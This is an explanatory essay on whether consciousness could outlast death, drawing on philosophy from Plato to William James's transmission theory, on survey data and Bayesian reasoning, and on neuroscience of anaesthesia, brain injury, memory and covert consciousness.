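# Whether Consciousness Could Persist After Death

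## What it would mean for consciousness to outlast death

Consciousness would persist after death if experience continued once a person's brain had stopped working for good. In Plato's *Phaedo*, Socrates argues that the soul lives on without the body and that a philosopher should even welcome the separation. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus thought that a person ceases to exist at death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Afterlife* begins with that disagreement and holds that philosophers still cannot rule out an afterlife as impossible.

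Consciousness here means having any experience at all, even an itch or a dream. A state is conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. A dreamer is conscious during the dream even if they lie still, respond to nobody and remember nothing by morning. Responsiveness and later memory are therefore only evidence of consciousness, and sometimes poor evidence.

### Cardiac arrest, clinical death and brain death

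In cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping blood, and the brain fails almost at once. According to Shemie and Gardiner (2018), in *Circulatory Arrest, Brain Arrest and Death Determination*, consciousness and EEG activity (the brain's electrical activity recorded by electrodes on the scalp) both disappear within 30 seconds of an abrupt arrest. If blood flow returns quickly, brain function may too.

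A person who is clinically dead has no heartbeat, breathing or reflexes and does not respond to standard tests. In earlier centuries, people simply called this death. *Neuro-functional modeling of near-death experiences in contexts of altered states of consciousness* (Romand and Ehret, 2023) reports that doctors can now sometimes reverse clinical death after 10 to 15 minutes or longer, and concludes that it is not death.

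Brain death is the complete and permanent loss of consciousness, brainstem reflexes and the capacity to breathe. Romand and Ehret know of no patient who recovered after meeting the criteria for it. Nobody knows exactly how long a brain can go without blood and still recover. Doctors often cite 8 to 10 minutes as the limit for a return to normal function, but Shemie and Gardiner point out that the limit depends on the circumstances of the cardiac arrest.

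Doctors also distinguish an irreversible loss, which nothing could undo, from a permanent one, which will not undo itself and in which nobody is going to intervene. *Foundations for consensus on establishing a unified definition of death* (Procaccio, Glazier and colleagues, 2026) reports a poll of 42 specialists from 18 countries, at least three-quarters of whom agreed that death is the permanent absence of brain function. The specialists agreed much less on clinical practice and did not settle which definition every country should adopt. They did accept that, after doctors withdraw an adult's life support, five minutes without circulation is enough to declare death. At that point the brain is inactive, but its loss of function may still be reversible.

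For consciousness to outlast death, it would have to continue after the brain has permanently stopped working. Much of the evidence comes from people whose hearts stopped and whose brains recovered, including many who report near-death experiences (vivid experiences while they were, or thought they were, close to death). Because they recovered, none of them had permanently lost brain function. To infer survival from their reports, one would have to show that the experiences happened while the brain was not working, and that if consciousness can continue for some minutes without a working brain, it can continue without one indefinitely.

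Brain death itself has some critics. *Incoherence in the Brain Death Guideline Regarding Brain Blood Flow Testing* objects that nobody has validated the bedside tests for ruling out awareness, and that some unresponsive coma patients turn out to be aware. The objection matters a great deal for medicine and organ donation, but it gives little support to the idea that consciousness survives death, because a misdiagnosed patient who was still aware would presumably be relying on working brain tissue.

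### Two theses and three outcomes

Most of the dispute is over which of two contradictory claims is true. The dependence thesis is that a human being needs a working brain to have experiences. The independence thesis is that human experience can occur without one.

Calling a brain "necessary" for experience could mean that experience without one is inconceivable, or only that the laws of nature do not allow it. Evidence from neurology can support the second reading at most, and a religious believer may accept that reading while holding that God can override the laws. The independence thesis is weaker than a belief in survival, because experience might continue for an hour without a brain and then fade. Proving the thesis would remove the largest obstacle to survival, but survival would still need its own argument.

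Death might be followed by personal survival, impersonal continuation or oblivion. In personal survival, experience continues and belongs to the person who died. In impersonal continuation, some kind of consciousness continues, but without that person's memories, character or point of view. Oblivion is the permanent absence of experience. Closer To Truth's *Life after Death* uses an image from Indian philosophy to contrast the first two: a person may "eat sugar", keeping a separate identity, or "be sugar", absorbed into a cosmic consciousness. Living on in other people's memories, as when Americans speak of "the immortal Babe Ruth", is not survival in either sense, because it gives the dead no experiences. Bodily resurrection and copying a mind into a computer are separate proposals, because either could start experience afresh after a gap in which nothing had persisted.

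### Why oblivion is not darkness

Oblivion would be the absence of experience, but people who try to imagine it tend to picture experiences such as blackness, silence or an endless wait. In his *Letter to Menoeceus*, which survives in Diogenes Laertius's lives of the philosophers, the *Vitae philosophorum*, Epicurus reasoned that death is nothing to us because good and bad both require awareness and death is "the privation of all awareness". The letter's best-known line, "when death is come, we are not", means that a person never exists at the same time as their own death.

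The Roman poet Lucretius, who put Epicurus's philosophy into verse in *On the Nature of Things*, argued that a man who dreads rotting in the ground or being eaten by animals mistakenly imagines that part of him will stand beside his corpse and pity it. Lucretius also compared death to the time before birth, noting that Rome's wars with Carthage caused no distress to anyone not yet born. The usual modern comparison is dreamless sleep, which works until the sleeper wakes and notices that time has passed, something the dead would never do if death is oblivion.

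This is an account of what oblivion would be, not an argument that oblivion is what happens. Epicurus had separate reasons for thinking that it is (he believed the soul was made of atoms that scatter at death). Our inability to imagine oblivion, which the philosopher Ronald Dworkin called "itself unimaginable", isn't evidence that consciousness survives death either. Imagining a state from the inside means imagining experiencing it, so we couldn't imagine oblivion that way whether or not it awaits us.

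### Theories of mind and what they imply

Physicalists hold that everything, including consciousness, is physical or wholly determined by the physical. On this view, a pain either is a process in the nervous system or is determined by such processes, much as the arrangement of a statue's clay determines its shape.

Property dualists agree that the brain is physical but think it has experiential properties that are not physical. The philosopher David Chalmers is the best-known property dualist, and Kuhn stresses in *A Landscape of Consciousness* that Chalmers is not arguing for immortal souls.

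Substance dualists hold that the mind or soul is a thing distinct from the body. *Christian physicalism and the biblical argument for dualism* describes René Descartes's version, in which the soul has no parts and all its properties are forms of thought.

Panpsychists hold that some simple form of experience is a basic feature of matter. Their main difficulty is explaining how many simple experiences could combine into one person's point of view.

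Idealists hold that reality is fundamentally mental and that matter is how it appears. Many of them think a living brain is what a person's mental activity looks like from outside.

Robert Lawrence Kuhn, who created the television series *Closer To Truth*, has surveyed the theories of consciousness and given a tentative verdict on survival for each family of them. Each verdict assumes that the theory is true, so a verdict of "certain" does not mean that Kuhn endorses the theory.

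| Theory | What it implies about death | Kuhn's verdict on survival | Where the verdict is open to dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicalism | Experience ends with the working brain | "Almost impossible"; "unlikely" for non-reductive forms | The exceptions he allows are not cases of consciousness persisting |
| Property dualism | Experiential properties probably go when the brain does | No separate verdict | His reason for calling survival certain under dualism requires a soul |
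| Substance dualism | The soul could outlast the body | "Certain" | The soul might need the body in order to exist |
| Panpsychism | Simple experience stays in the matter; the person probably does not | "Unlikely" | Impersonal continuation fares better than personal survival |
| Idealism | Mind of some kind continues | "Almost certain" | What continues is usually not the individual |

A soul distinct from the body would not be certain to survive death, because it could still depend on the body, as a flame depends on a candle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a soul could come into existence when a body reaches a certain organisation and cease to exist when that organisation breaks down. Descartes's soul is less vulnerable because it has no parts to break up into, but even that soul lasts only as long as God sustains it.

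The verdict on idealism does not separate personal survival from impersonal continuation. Closer To Truth concedes that survival under idealism usually means expansion or absorption into something larger, which is impersonal. Idealists also have to explain what happens to an individual mind when the brain, which they regard as its outward appearance, decays, because the claim that everything is mental does not settle this.

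Kuhn's exceptions for physicalism are odder. One is the block universe, a view of time on which past, present and future are equally real. Albert Einstein drew on this view to console the family of his friend Michele Besso after Besso's death. A block universe would give Besso's life a permanent place in time, but it would not add any experiences after his last one.

Someone can reject physicalism and still expect consciousness to end at death. David Hume thought philosophers' idea of substance, material or immaterial, was too unclear to prove anything from. He still argued in "Of the Immortality of the Soul" that mind and body probably perish together, because they grow, weaken and sicken together. Bertrand Russell held that mind and matter are both built out of something more basic. He argued in "Do We Survive Death?" that memory and habit make someone the same person over time, and that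 both depend on a brain structure that death destroys. Conversely, Christian physicalists deny that there is an immaterial soul but expect to be resurrected.

### What philosophers and the public believe

Philosophers lean towards physicalism without being anywhere near unanimous. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, from a poll of 1,785 professional philosophers in late 2020, 52% accepted or leaned towards physicalism about the mind and 32% towards non-physicalism. A separate question on consciousness drew about a thousand answers:

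- functionalism (a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role): 33%
- dualism: 22%
- identity theory (mental states simply are brain states): 13%
- panpsychism: 8%
- eliminativism (consciousness, as usually understood, does not exist): 5%

On the external world, 7% favoured idealism. Fewer than a quarter of the philosophers invited completed the survey, and it leans heavily towards English-language philosophy, so these figures are rough, but they fit the point about Hume and Russell. Only 19% leaned towards theism, well below the share rejecting physicalism, so many non-physicalists cannot be getting their view of the mind from belief in God. Of those who answered the question, 62% thought there is a "hard problem" of why physical processes come with experience. They cannot all be non-physicalists, unless the people who answered that question were very unlike the rest.

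*Believing in Spirits and Life After Death Is Common Around the World* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of more than 50,000 adults that asked directly about life after death. Across 35 countries, a median of 64% said there is definitely or probably life after death, ranging from 85% in Indonesia to 38% in Sweden, with the United States at 70%. Religion does not account for all of this belief, since 42% of religiously unaffiliated Americans shared it. The belief is not dying out with older generations either. In Britain, 64% of adults under 35 expected an afterlife, compared with 43% of those over 50.

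The interviewers did not define "life after death". In India, 43% said there is life after death while 48% said they believe in reincarnation, so some believers in reincarnation evidently did not count it as life after death. The 64% therefore cannot be read as the share of people who believe in personal survival, still less as the share who hold any particular theory of the mind. Laypeople are less settled on such theories anyway. In *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness (2025)*, people answered the same questions about consciousness and digestion, and they generally treated digestion as physical but gave mixed answers about consciousness.

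### How evidence should change the odds

Widespread belief is weak evidence here, since people would probably hope for an afterlife whether or not there was one. That is an informal use of Bayes' rule, which states how far a piece of evidence should shift confidence between a hypothesis H and a rival R. In its odds form, with E for the evidence:

P(H given E) / P(R given E) = [P(H) / P(R)] × [P(E given H) / P(E given R)]

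The odds of one hypothesis against another, after seeing the evidence, are the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. If the ratio is 1, the odds stay the same.

How strongly reports from the dying or apparent messages from the dead support survival depends a lot on how often they would occur if death were oblivion. Suppose, for comparison, that the odds of a house fire on a given evening are perhaps 1 to 1,000, and that a smoke alarm sounds in 95% of fires but also on 5% of evenings when someone is frying onions. If it sounds while someone is frying, the likelihood ratio is 95/5, or 19, so the odds of a fire rise to 19 to 1,000, a little under 2%. In an empty house with the same starting odds, where the alarm goes off by mistake one evening in a thousand,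 the ratio is 950 and the odds of a fire become nearly even. The alarm detects fires equally well in both houses, but a false alarm is much less likely in the empty one.

The starting odds of survival depend partly on how likely one thinks each theory of mind is. Someone who gives substance dualism a 10% chance of being true, and survival a 50% chance if it is, gives survival at least a 5% chance overall. A convinced physicalist starts with a much lower probability and needs evidence with a much larger likelihood ratio to reach the same final probability.

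The likelihood ratio is harder to work out for survival than for fires. The claim that some consciousness outlasts death doesn't by itself give any probability that a medium will name a dead man's dog. To get one, a believer has to add that the dead remember their dogs, wish to communicate and have some means of doing it. These are auxiliary assumptions, extra claims that a hypothesis needs before it predicts anything observable. They can raise the likelihood ratio, but survival together with these three claims is less probable at the outset than survival alone.

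## The evidence that experience depends on the brain

The case for oblivion rests on evidence from living people. When drugs, electric currents, injury or disease change their brains, their experience changes too, often in very specific ways, and sometimes it seems to stop. This is what one would expect if the dependence thesis is true.

Brain scans alone are weaker evidence than seeing what happens to experience when the brain changes. A scan of someone looking at a face shows only that the brain activity and the experience occur together. If changing the brain also changes the experience, that shows the brain affects it.

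### General anaesthesia

An anaesthetist can make a patient unresponsive in about a minute and wake them by stopping the drug. Propofol, the usual injected anaesthetic, strengthens the effect of GABA, the main chemical brain cells use to inhibit each other. Most patients who wake from it report no experiences from that time, and many feel that no time has passed.

Ketamine works differently, mostly by blocking receptors for the brain's main excitatory chemical. A person on an anaesthetic dose is just as unresponsive but often describes vivid dreams afterwards. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* likens anaesthesia with propofol or xenon to non-REM sleep, and anaesthesia with ketamine to REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams. Patients in both groups would fail to squeeze a hand when asked, but their brain activity and later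 reports differ.

Electrical stimulation of the brain can also rouse an animal that is still receiving an anaesthetic. In 2020 Michelle Redinbaugh and colleagues anaesthetised macaques and sent 50 electrical pulses a second into the central thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. The monkeys opened their eyes and moved, then became unresponsive again when the current stopped. Monkeys can't report whether they felt anything, so this is stronger evidence about wakefulness than about experience.

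### The perturbational complexity index

The perturbational complexity index is an attempt to detect consciousness without asking the patient anything. A researcher holds a magnetic coil against the head and sends a brief pulse that excites a patch of cortex (the brain's outer layer), while EEG electrodes record the response. *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience* explains that the pulse is needed because similar spontaneous activity can occur in conscious and unconscious brains, whereas the response to a pulse reveals how far activity can spread and how much it varies as it spreads.

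Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, describe the calculation. From repeated pulses, they estimate where in the cortex the electrical currents arose. They then build a table with a row for each place and a column for each moment from 8 to 300 milliseconds after the pulse, entering 1 where the activity is statistically significant and 0 where it isn't. A compression algorithm of the kind used in zip files counts how many distinct patterns it needs to rebuild the table. The index is

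PCI = (c × log₂L) / (L × H)

where c is the number of patterns, L is the number of entries and H is the entropy of the table. If p is the share of 1s, H = −p log₂p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Dividing by H corrects for the fact that a table made up almost entirely of 0s is easy to compress however they are arranged. A repetitive echo scores near 0 and a highly varied one nearer 1.

Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, calibrated the index on 150 people who were either healthy or brain-injured but able to communicate. The researchers used participants' own reports to determine whether they had been conscious. A threshold of 0.31 separated conscious from unconscious conditions without error. Scores were above the threshold during wakefulness, dreaming and ketamine anaesthesia, and below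 it during non-REM sleep without reported experience and anaesthesia with propofol, midazolam or xenon. The index therefore tracks reported experience more closely than wakefulness or responsiveness.

Casarotto and colleagues chose the threshold to fit these same 150 people, so the perfect score somewhat overstates its accuracy. It has performed well since. It classed as conscious 94.7% of the 38 minimally conscious patients they tested, who show slight or inconsistent signs of awareness. Sinitsyn and colleagues used the same threshold in Moscow, and it classed 11 of 12 such patients as conscious. *Quantifying arousal and awareness in altered states of consciousness* found the threshold consistent with recordings from sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury.

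*Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity in the brain* suggests why the score falls. Unresponsive patients scored 0.13 to 0.30, compared with 0.32 to 0.64 for healthy people who were awake. The patients' neurons fell silent soon after responding to the pulse, as neurons do in deep sleep, and this broke the chain of cause and effect. The complexity of the brain's response stopped growing after about 197 milliseconds, compared with 272 in the healthy group.

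The index sometimes fails to detect consciousness. *Assessing awareness in severe Alzheimer's disease* used a variant with a threshold of about 21, and one healthy volunteer scored 13 while the other five scored between 34 and 45. A higher score also does not simply mean more consciousness. In *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, Ziemann, Bai and colleagues (2026) report lower scores in people with schizophrenia than in healthy people, although nobody thinks they are less than fully conscious.

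### Electrical stimulation

Surgeons treating epilepsy sometimes keep patients awake while applying small currents to the brain, which has no pain receptors. Stimulating the visual cortex makes patients see flashes, and stimulating the touch cortex makes them feel tingling. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, who mapped the cortex this way in Montreal, got much richer results from the temporal lobe, including music, voices and scenes that seemed to come from the patient's past, but in only 40 of 520 patients.

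In 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues electrically stimulated an area on the underside of a patient's brain that responds to faces. "You just turned into somebody else," the patient told the doctor. The doctor's face looked distorted to the patient, but the rest of the scene looked normal. When the researchers only pretended to switch on the current, the patient noticed no change.

Penfield became sympathetic to dualism, partly because his electrode never made a patient decide or believe anything. Later work weakens that argument. In 2009 Michel Desmurget and colleagues stimulated the parietal cortex of patients during brain surgery, and the patients felt a strong desire to move a hand or speak. With a stronger current, some believed they had moved, although their muscles showed no activity.

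Stimulation can block experiences too. A magnetic pulse to the visual cortex about a tenth of a second after letters flash on a screen can prevent a person from seeing them. The evidence that a current can switch off consciousness as a whole is much weaker. In 2014 Mohamad Koubeissi and colleagues described a woman who stopped reading and stared blankly whenever they stimulated a spot near the claustrum, a thin sheet of cells beneath the cortex. She resumed when the current stopped and remembered nothing of the interval. But this was only one patient, she may have been conscious and unable to respond, and a later attempt with five other patients did not reproduce the effect.

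### Injuries that remove one capacity

Damage to a region on the underside of the visual cortex can eliminate colour vision while leaving the rest of sight largely intact. The neurologist Oliver Sacks described a painter who saw only in shades of grey after a car accident. The painter knew which colours things should be but could no longer picture them, and he dreamed in black and white. A fault in his eyes or their signals would not explain why he also lost colour from his imagination and dreams.

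Gennaro and Fishman (2015), in *The Argument from Brain Damage Vindicated*, catalogue many such losses:

- Damage to the fusiform gyrus can leave people able to see that something is a face but unable to recognise whose it is.
- Damage to an area called MT/V5 can remove the perception of motion while stationary objects remain visible.
- People with damage to the amygdala often fail to show fear of things that frighten others.
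- People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, are more inclined to judge attempted murder morally acceptable.

The best-known case of lost restraint is Phineas Gage, a railway worker who became rude and impulsive after an iron bar went through his frontal lobes in 1848. There are few first-hand accounts of Gage, and he later kept a job driving stagecoaches, so the modern studies of moral judgment are better evidence.

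These losses are selective, which matters because one might compare general slowness or confusion to tiredness. Some patients can no longer recognize faces but still recognize objects, while others have the reverse problem. Gennaro and Fishman note that damage to the prefrontal cortex can severely impair decision-making without harming working memory.

Some patients with brain damage do not notice that their arm is paralysed. They may insist that it is fine or claim that it belongs to the doctor. If the mind were undamaged and only the body impaired, one would expect them to notice the paralysis, just as people notice a broken arm.

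According to *Illuminating consciousness*, no single brain region is both necessary and sufficient for being conscious while awake. The paper reports that damage to the brainstem typically causes immediate coma, but that people can also lose consciousness with the brainstem intact.

### Memory

In 1953 a surgeon removed most of the hippocampus from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Molaison could still hold a conversation and remember much of his childhood, but he formed almost no lasting memories of events in the remaining 55 years of his life. The inability to form new memories is called anterograde amnesia. Damage to the same area can also cause retrograde amnesia, the loss of memories from before the injury.

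People with Alzheimer's disease usually lose recent memories first. Gennaro and Fishman describe a proposed result called the "petrified self", in which patients still think of themselves as they were years earlier. This may be why some are unaware of their illness.

Experiments on animals can show whether a memory has been destroyed or has only become unreachable, which human cases like these can't. Researchers genetically alter a mouse so that the cells active while it learns something become sensitive to light. They can then reactivate those cells by shining light through an optical fibre.

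In 2012 Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues in Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory at MIT labelled the hippocampal cells that were active while mice received shocks in one box, so that light could later reactivate those cells. In a different box, where nothing bad had ever happened, the mice froze in fear when the light came on. Mice whose labelled cells came from a harmless experience did not. A year later the group created a false memory. They labelled the cells that were active in a safe box, then reactivated them while shocking the mice somewhere else. The mice were afterwards afraid of the safe box.

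In 2014, Sadegh Nabavi and colleagues switched a memory off and on again in rats. They taught the rats to fear stimulation of certain nerve fibres leading to the amygdala. Slow pulses of light, which weaken the connections between cells, removed the fear, and fast pulses, which strengthen them, restored it.

In 2015, Tomás Ryan and colleagues restored a fear memory that mice seemed to have lost to amnesia. Just after training, they gave the mice a drug that blocks protein production, and the mice later showed little fear in the box where they had been shocked. Activating the labelled cells with light brought the fear back. The memory had survived in the cells, so its return is not evidence that memories can survive without the brain. In 2009, Jin-Hee Han and colleagues had killed the cells most involved in a fear memory, and the fear disappeared and did not return. Killing a similar number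 of other cells in the same region had no such effect.

Freezing is only behaviour, and a mouse's fear of a box is much simpler than a person's memory of their wedding, which probably involves cells in many brain regions. Still, these experiments go well beyond correlation, because changing particular cells produced, altered, hid or removed what the animal had learned.

This matters for personal survival if Russell, and many philosophers since John Locke, were right to tie a person's identity to memory. A believer in souls can disagree, and Molaison did remain Molaison after he lost the ability to form new memories. But if a soul kept none of a dead woman's memories or character, it would be hard to say how her survival differed from impersonal continuation. She could not recognise her husband, and a medium could not pass on anything she knew.

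Personal survival therefore needs memories to outlast the tissue that stores them. Either a second copy exists outside the brain, or something restores the memories after death. If there is a second copy, it is odd that people with amnesia can't use it. Restoration would also have to do more than preserve the mind as it was at death, because someone who dies with advanced Alzheimer's would need to get back what the disease took years before. (Some dementia patients do reportedly become lucid shortly before death, which defenders of the transmission theory count in its favour.)

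### From damaged parts to a dead brain

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini and the physicist Sonya Bahar build an argument on this kind of evidence. *The Myth of an Afterlife ch 6* quotes their summary of it, which comes to this:

1. Each mental function takes place within particular structures of the brain.
2. A function cannot outlast the structures in which it takes place.
3. Those structures do not survive the death of the brain.
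4. So no mental function survives the death of the brain.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise goes beyond the evidence. Injuries show that living people need a certain structure to see colour, but that alone doesn't establish that seeing colour happens inside that structure and could happen nowhere else. Piccinini and Bahar accept that they cannot definitively disprove nonphysical minds, any more than they can disprove unicorns, and they put the burden of proof on believers.

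When Piccinini announced the argument in a blog post, *Against the Afterlife*, a reader objected that "pure awareness" might survive even if vision, memory and other specific functions did not. Piccinini replied that he counts awareness as a mental function. The argument then covers awareness, but its first premise needs evidence about awareness in particular, which cases of people who lose colour vision or the ability to recognise faces don't provide.

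Gennaro and Fishman argue that dependence on the brain is the best explanation of the evidence, whether each mental function has its own location or is spread across the brain. They also adopt the historian Richard Carrier's version of the argument's final step: if destroying parts of the brain destroys parts of the mind, then destroying the whole brain destroys the whole mind.

Further brain damage can occasionally restore a lost function. A cat that loses the visual cortex on one side ignores things in the opposite half of its view, but in 1966 the neuroscientist James Sprague found that damaging part of the midbrain on the other side could restore its ability to turn towards them. The first injury had upset a balance between the two sides, and the second partly corrected it. The cat recovered by using brain tissue it still had, so this gives no reason to expect recovery when no tissue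 is left working.

The more serious gap in the evidence from injuries to single brain regions is that some bare awareness might remain after every particular capacity had gone. The case against this depends on events that affect the whole brain. People do not seem to keep a bare awareness under propofol, in a coma or within 30 seconds of an abrupt cardiac arrest, and most of those who recover report no experience at all. Even if bare awareness did persist, it would be impersonal continuation. Gennaro and Fishman say that a soul without a brain would have so few properties that it would be effectively indistinguishable from nothing. That is too strong if the soul were still aware, but it would not be the person who had died.

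Hugh Mellor, like Hume and Russell before him, accepted this dependence without being a physicalist. In a 2004 reply to the dualist Richard Swinburne, he held that the existence of conscious experience depends on having a body.

Gennaro and Fishman also put their case in terms of Bayes' rule, arguing that the effects of brain damage are highly probable if the mind depends entirely on the brain and highly improbable if it can operate independently. Whether the second claim is true depends on the kind of soul. If the soul did its own thinking and used the brain only to work the body, an injury should not have taken the colour out of the painter's dreams, so the likelihood ratio strongly favours dependence. But some people who say that the brain only transmits consciousness believe that the soul needs the brain during life and stops needing it at death. That hypothesis predicts the same losses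 from the same injuries, so the ratio is close to 1. Its weakness is that it also assumes the need ends at death, which nothing about brain damage supports.

### Lost reports and lost experience

All of this evidence relies on reports, or on tests calibrated against reports, but some experiences go unreported. People forget dreams, and patients given low doses of the sedative midazolam can talk with the doctor during a procedure and remember none of it later.

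Anaesthetists can test for awareness during surgery. Before giving the drug that paralyses the muscles, they inflate a cuff around one forearm to keep the drug out, so the patient can still move that hand. They then ask the patient to squeeze. In 2017 Robert Sanders and colleagues reported that 4.6% of 260 patients responded after doctors had put in the breathing tube. None of the patients they questioned afterwards remembered it. In a 2023 study of adults aged 18 to 40, 11% responded. By contrast, only one or two patients in a thousand remember being aware during surgery when researchers ask them directly. Relying on memory alone would therefore miss most of the awareness that the squeeze test detects.

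Brain injury can hide consciousness for much longer. McDonough (2026), in *The Covert Consciousness Dilemma*, recounts the 2006 study that made this widely known. Its subject was a woman in a vegetative state, who was awake at times but showed no purposeful behaviour. Researchers asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home, and each request produced the same pattern of brain activity in her as in healthy volunteers. McDonough also describes a man who, after recovering, vividly remembered conversations around him from when nobody realised he was aware.

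Researchers have since tested larger groups. For *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (2024), Bodien, Allanson and colleagues gave similar tasks to patients at six centres, using EEG, functional MRI (which tracks blood flow in the brain) or both. *BCI could help comatose patients communicate* (2026) describes a study in which Jan Claassen's team at Columbia University played patients a beeping tone and asked them to change its frequency by trying to open and close their hands, while a computer read their EEG.

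| Study | Patients | Test | Showed signs of consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casarotto and colleagues | 43 in a vegetative state | Complexity index above 0.31 | 9 (21%) |
| Sinitsyn and colleagues | 11 in a vegetative state | Complexity index above 0.31 | 4 (36%) |
| Bodien and colleagues | 241 who did not follow commands | Mental tasks during EEG or functional MRI | 60 (25%) |
| *BCI could help comatose patients communicate* | 41 unresponsive, within days of injury | Controlling a tone through EEG | About 1 in 3 |

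*Can she hear me?* applies the 25% figure to patients diagnosed as vegetative, but Bodien and colleagues also included patients who already showed some signs of awareness, such as following things with their eyes. Without those patients, the study's percentages imply that about 28 of 140 passed the test, or one in five. The pass rate also varied from 2% to 45% between centres.

On the other hand, the tests miss many conscious people. Of 112 patients in the same study who could follow commands at the bedside, 69 failed the scanner and EEG tasks. If the tests missed covertly conscious patients equally often, about two-thirds of the 241 would have been conscious, but there is no particular reason to think they did. McDonough reports that the neurologist David Fischer thinks current tests can establish that a patient has some consciousness but cannot completely rule it out.

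These studies don't make the independence thesis more likely, because in every one the sign of hidden consciousness was organised activity in the patient's brain. The patients could no longer move or speak on request, which Claassen's team traces to a breakdown in communication between the brain regions for higher thought and those that control the muscles.

A defender of independence could go further and suppose that experience also continues through deep propofol anaesthesia, when the complexity index is low, but leaves no memory. No existing test could refute this, because all of them rely on brain activity or behaviour. But it raises a problem for belief in personal survival. If a mind can store memories without a working brain, patients should remember their operations. If it can't, the dead would have no memories of their lives and would form no new ones. The defender might answer that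 a mind back in its body cannot reach memories it formed without the brain. But people do remember near-death experiences, so on this view those could not be memories of a mind working without a brain.

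## Whether the brain produces consciousness or transmits it

In *Human Immortality* (1898), the psychologist William James argued that someone could accept everything brain science had found about the mind and still expect to survive death. He thought that people who inferred the mind's death from its dependence on the brain had overlooked the transmission theory, the possibility that the brain lets through, or filters, a consciousness it does not produce.

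James told his audience at Harvard that his feelings about immortality had "never been of the keenest order", and he set out only to show that physiology does not rule it out.

### James's argument

The argument goes like this:

1. Thought is a function of the brain, in the sense that changes in one go with changes in the other.
2. A thing's function may be to produce something, to release it or to transmit it.
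3. Thought has to end with the brain only if the brain produces it.
4. The evidence shows that thought varies with the brain, but thought would do that whichever kind of function the brain had.
5. So the evidence does not force anyone to conclude that thought ends with the brain.

James accepted the first step in full, including the finding that particular regions handle sight, hearing and speech. His example of production was a kettle, without which there would be no steam. His example of release was a crossbow's trigger, which frees the string but does not supply the force.

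James gave a prism and an organ as examples of transmission. White light enters a prism from outside, and the prism bends and spreads it into colours. An organ's keys determine which notes sound by opening the pipes, but the air comes from a chest behind them. Smashing the prism would remove the colours but leave the sun unchanged. James suggested that a brain might similarly admit part of a larger consciousness into the physical world, and that this larger consciousness might continue after the brain decayed.

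Showing that the brain affects experience does not show that the brain produces it. Turning a prism changes the colours on a wall, but the prism does not produce the light. The same limit applies to experiments in which researchers switch an animal's memory off and on, although these are much stronger evidence of the brain's influence than the correlations William James had.

James expected people to object that transmission is a fantastic idea and production a sensible one. He replied that nobody can explain how a brain produces consciousness either. We understand how a kettle makes steam because water and steam are both moving molecules, whereas brain activity and experience seem to have nothing in common. He concluded that "for polemic purposes, the two theories are thus exactly on a par."

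Both the production theory and the transmission theory lack a mechanism, but the transmission theory assumes more. In addition to brains, it needs a consciousness outside them and some way for it to get in. James thought this was simpler, because consciousness would not have to start afresh in every new brain. But it isn't obvious that explaining how each brain starts a consciousness is harder than explaining the enormous mystery of one that exists outside brains.

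The argument succeeds against the claim that brain science proves by logic alone that death is the end. But showing that a theory is compatible with the evidence falls well short of giving a reason to believe it.

The philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart offered another comparison in 1906. A man shut up in a house can see the sky only through its windows, but he could still see it if he walked out. In *Final Reply*, Keith Augustine (2022) objects that this illustrates McTaggart's view without supporting it. We know that people can see the sky from outdoors because we have all done it.

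People who think the brain transmits consciousness now usually compare it to a radio. Chris Carter, in *Does Consciousness depend on the Brain?*, points out that anyone who smashed a radio and concluded that it had been producing the music would be wrong. But we have other evidence that radios receive a signal, since a second set picks up the same programme, a metal box blocks it, and an engineer can find the transmitter. Nobody has found comparable evidence for consciousness.

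### Schiller and Bergson

James credited the Oxford philosopher F. C. S. Schiller with an earlier version of the theory. In *Riddles of the Sphinx* (1891), Schiller described matter as machinery for restraining consciousness. He thought that forgetting, rather than remembering, needed a physical explanation. He also thought his view better explained why some patients regain a lost ability although the damaged tissue never grows back. He suggested that consciousness had turned the remaining tissue into a substitute. Neurologists now explain such recoveries by changes in the connections between surviving cells, which require nothing outside the brain.

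The French philosopher Henri Bergson held that the brain narrows the mind's attention to whatever helps the organism survive. According to Carter, Bergson also placed memories outside the brain and thought the brain screened most of them out. The mouse experiments make it hard, though not impossible, to believe that memories are stored outside the brain. A follower of Bergson could say that shining light on the labelled cells gave the mouse access to a memory stored elsewhere, but would then have to explain why killing those cells looks exactly like destroying the memory.

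### What part of the person would be left

Critics told James that his theory made personal survival impossible. If a brain separates a person's mind from a larger consciousness, then only the larger consciousness would remain when the brain is gone, and the continuation would be impersonal.

James answered in a preface to the second edition. He admitted that his talk of a "mother-sea" of consciousness had invited the objection, but said the theory did not require a single world-mind and allowed any number of minds behind the scenes. In the most individual version, each person's ordinary consciousness would be an extract from their own larger self. Whatever passed through the brain would leave a trace in that self, much as writing a cheque leaves a stub. After death these traces would make up the person's memories, which, he noted, were all that psychologists since Locke had thought personal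 survival required.

This makes the theory compatible with personal survival, which was James's only aim, but he gave no evidence that the stubs exist. People with amnesia would have to be unable to access them, as with any second copy of a person's memories. A larger self with a much longer existence might remember an earthly life only about as vividly as most of us remember a two-week childhood holiday. James conceded that the picture was closer to reincarnation than to the Christian idea of immortality.

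The view that the brain is only the mind's instrument has more trouble explaining changes in character than loss of memory. Augustine quotes a 1925 example from the philosopher C. D. Broad, in which a cheerful, kind man injures his head and becomes morose and murderous. On this view, the man must still be cheerful and kind inside, but his injured brain makes him express his kindness by attacking people with a carving-knife. Broad found this scarcely plausible, and it would mean that nobody could tell what anyone was really like.

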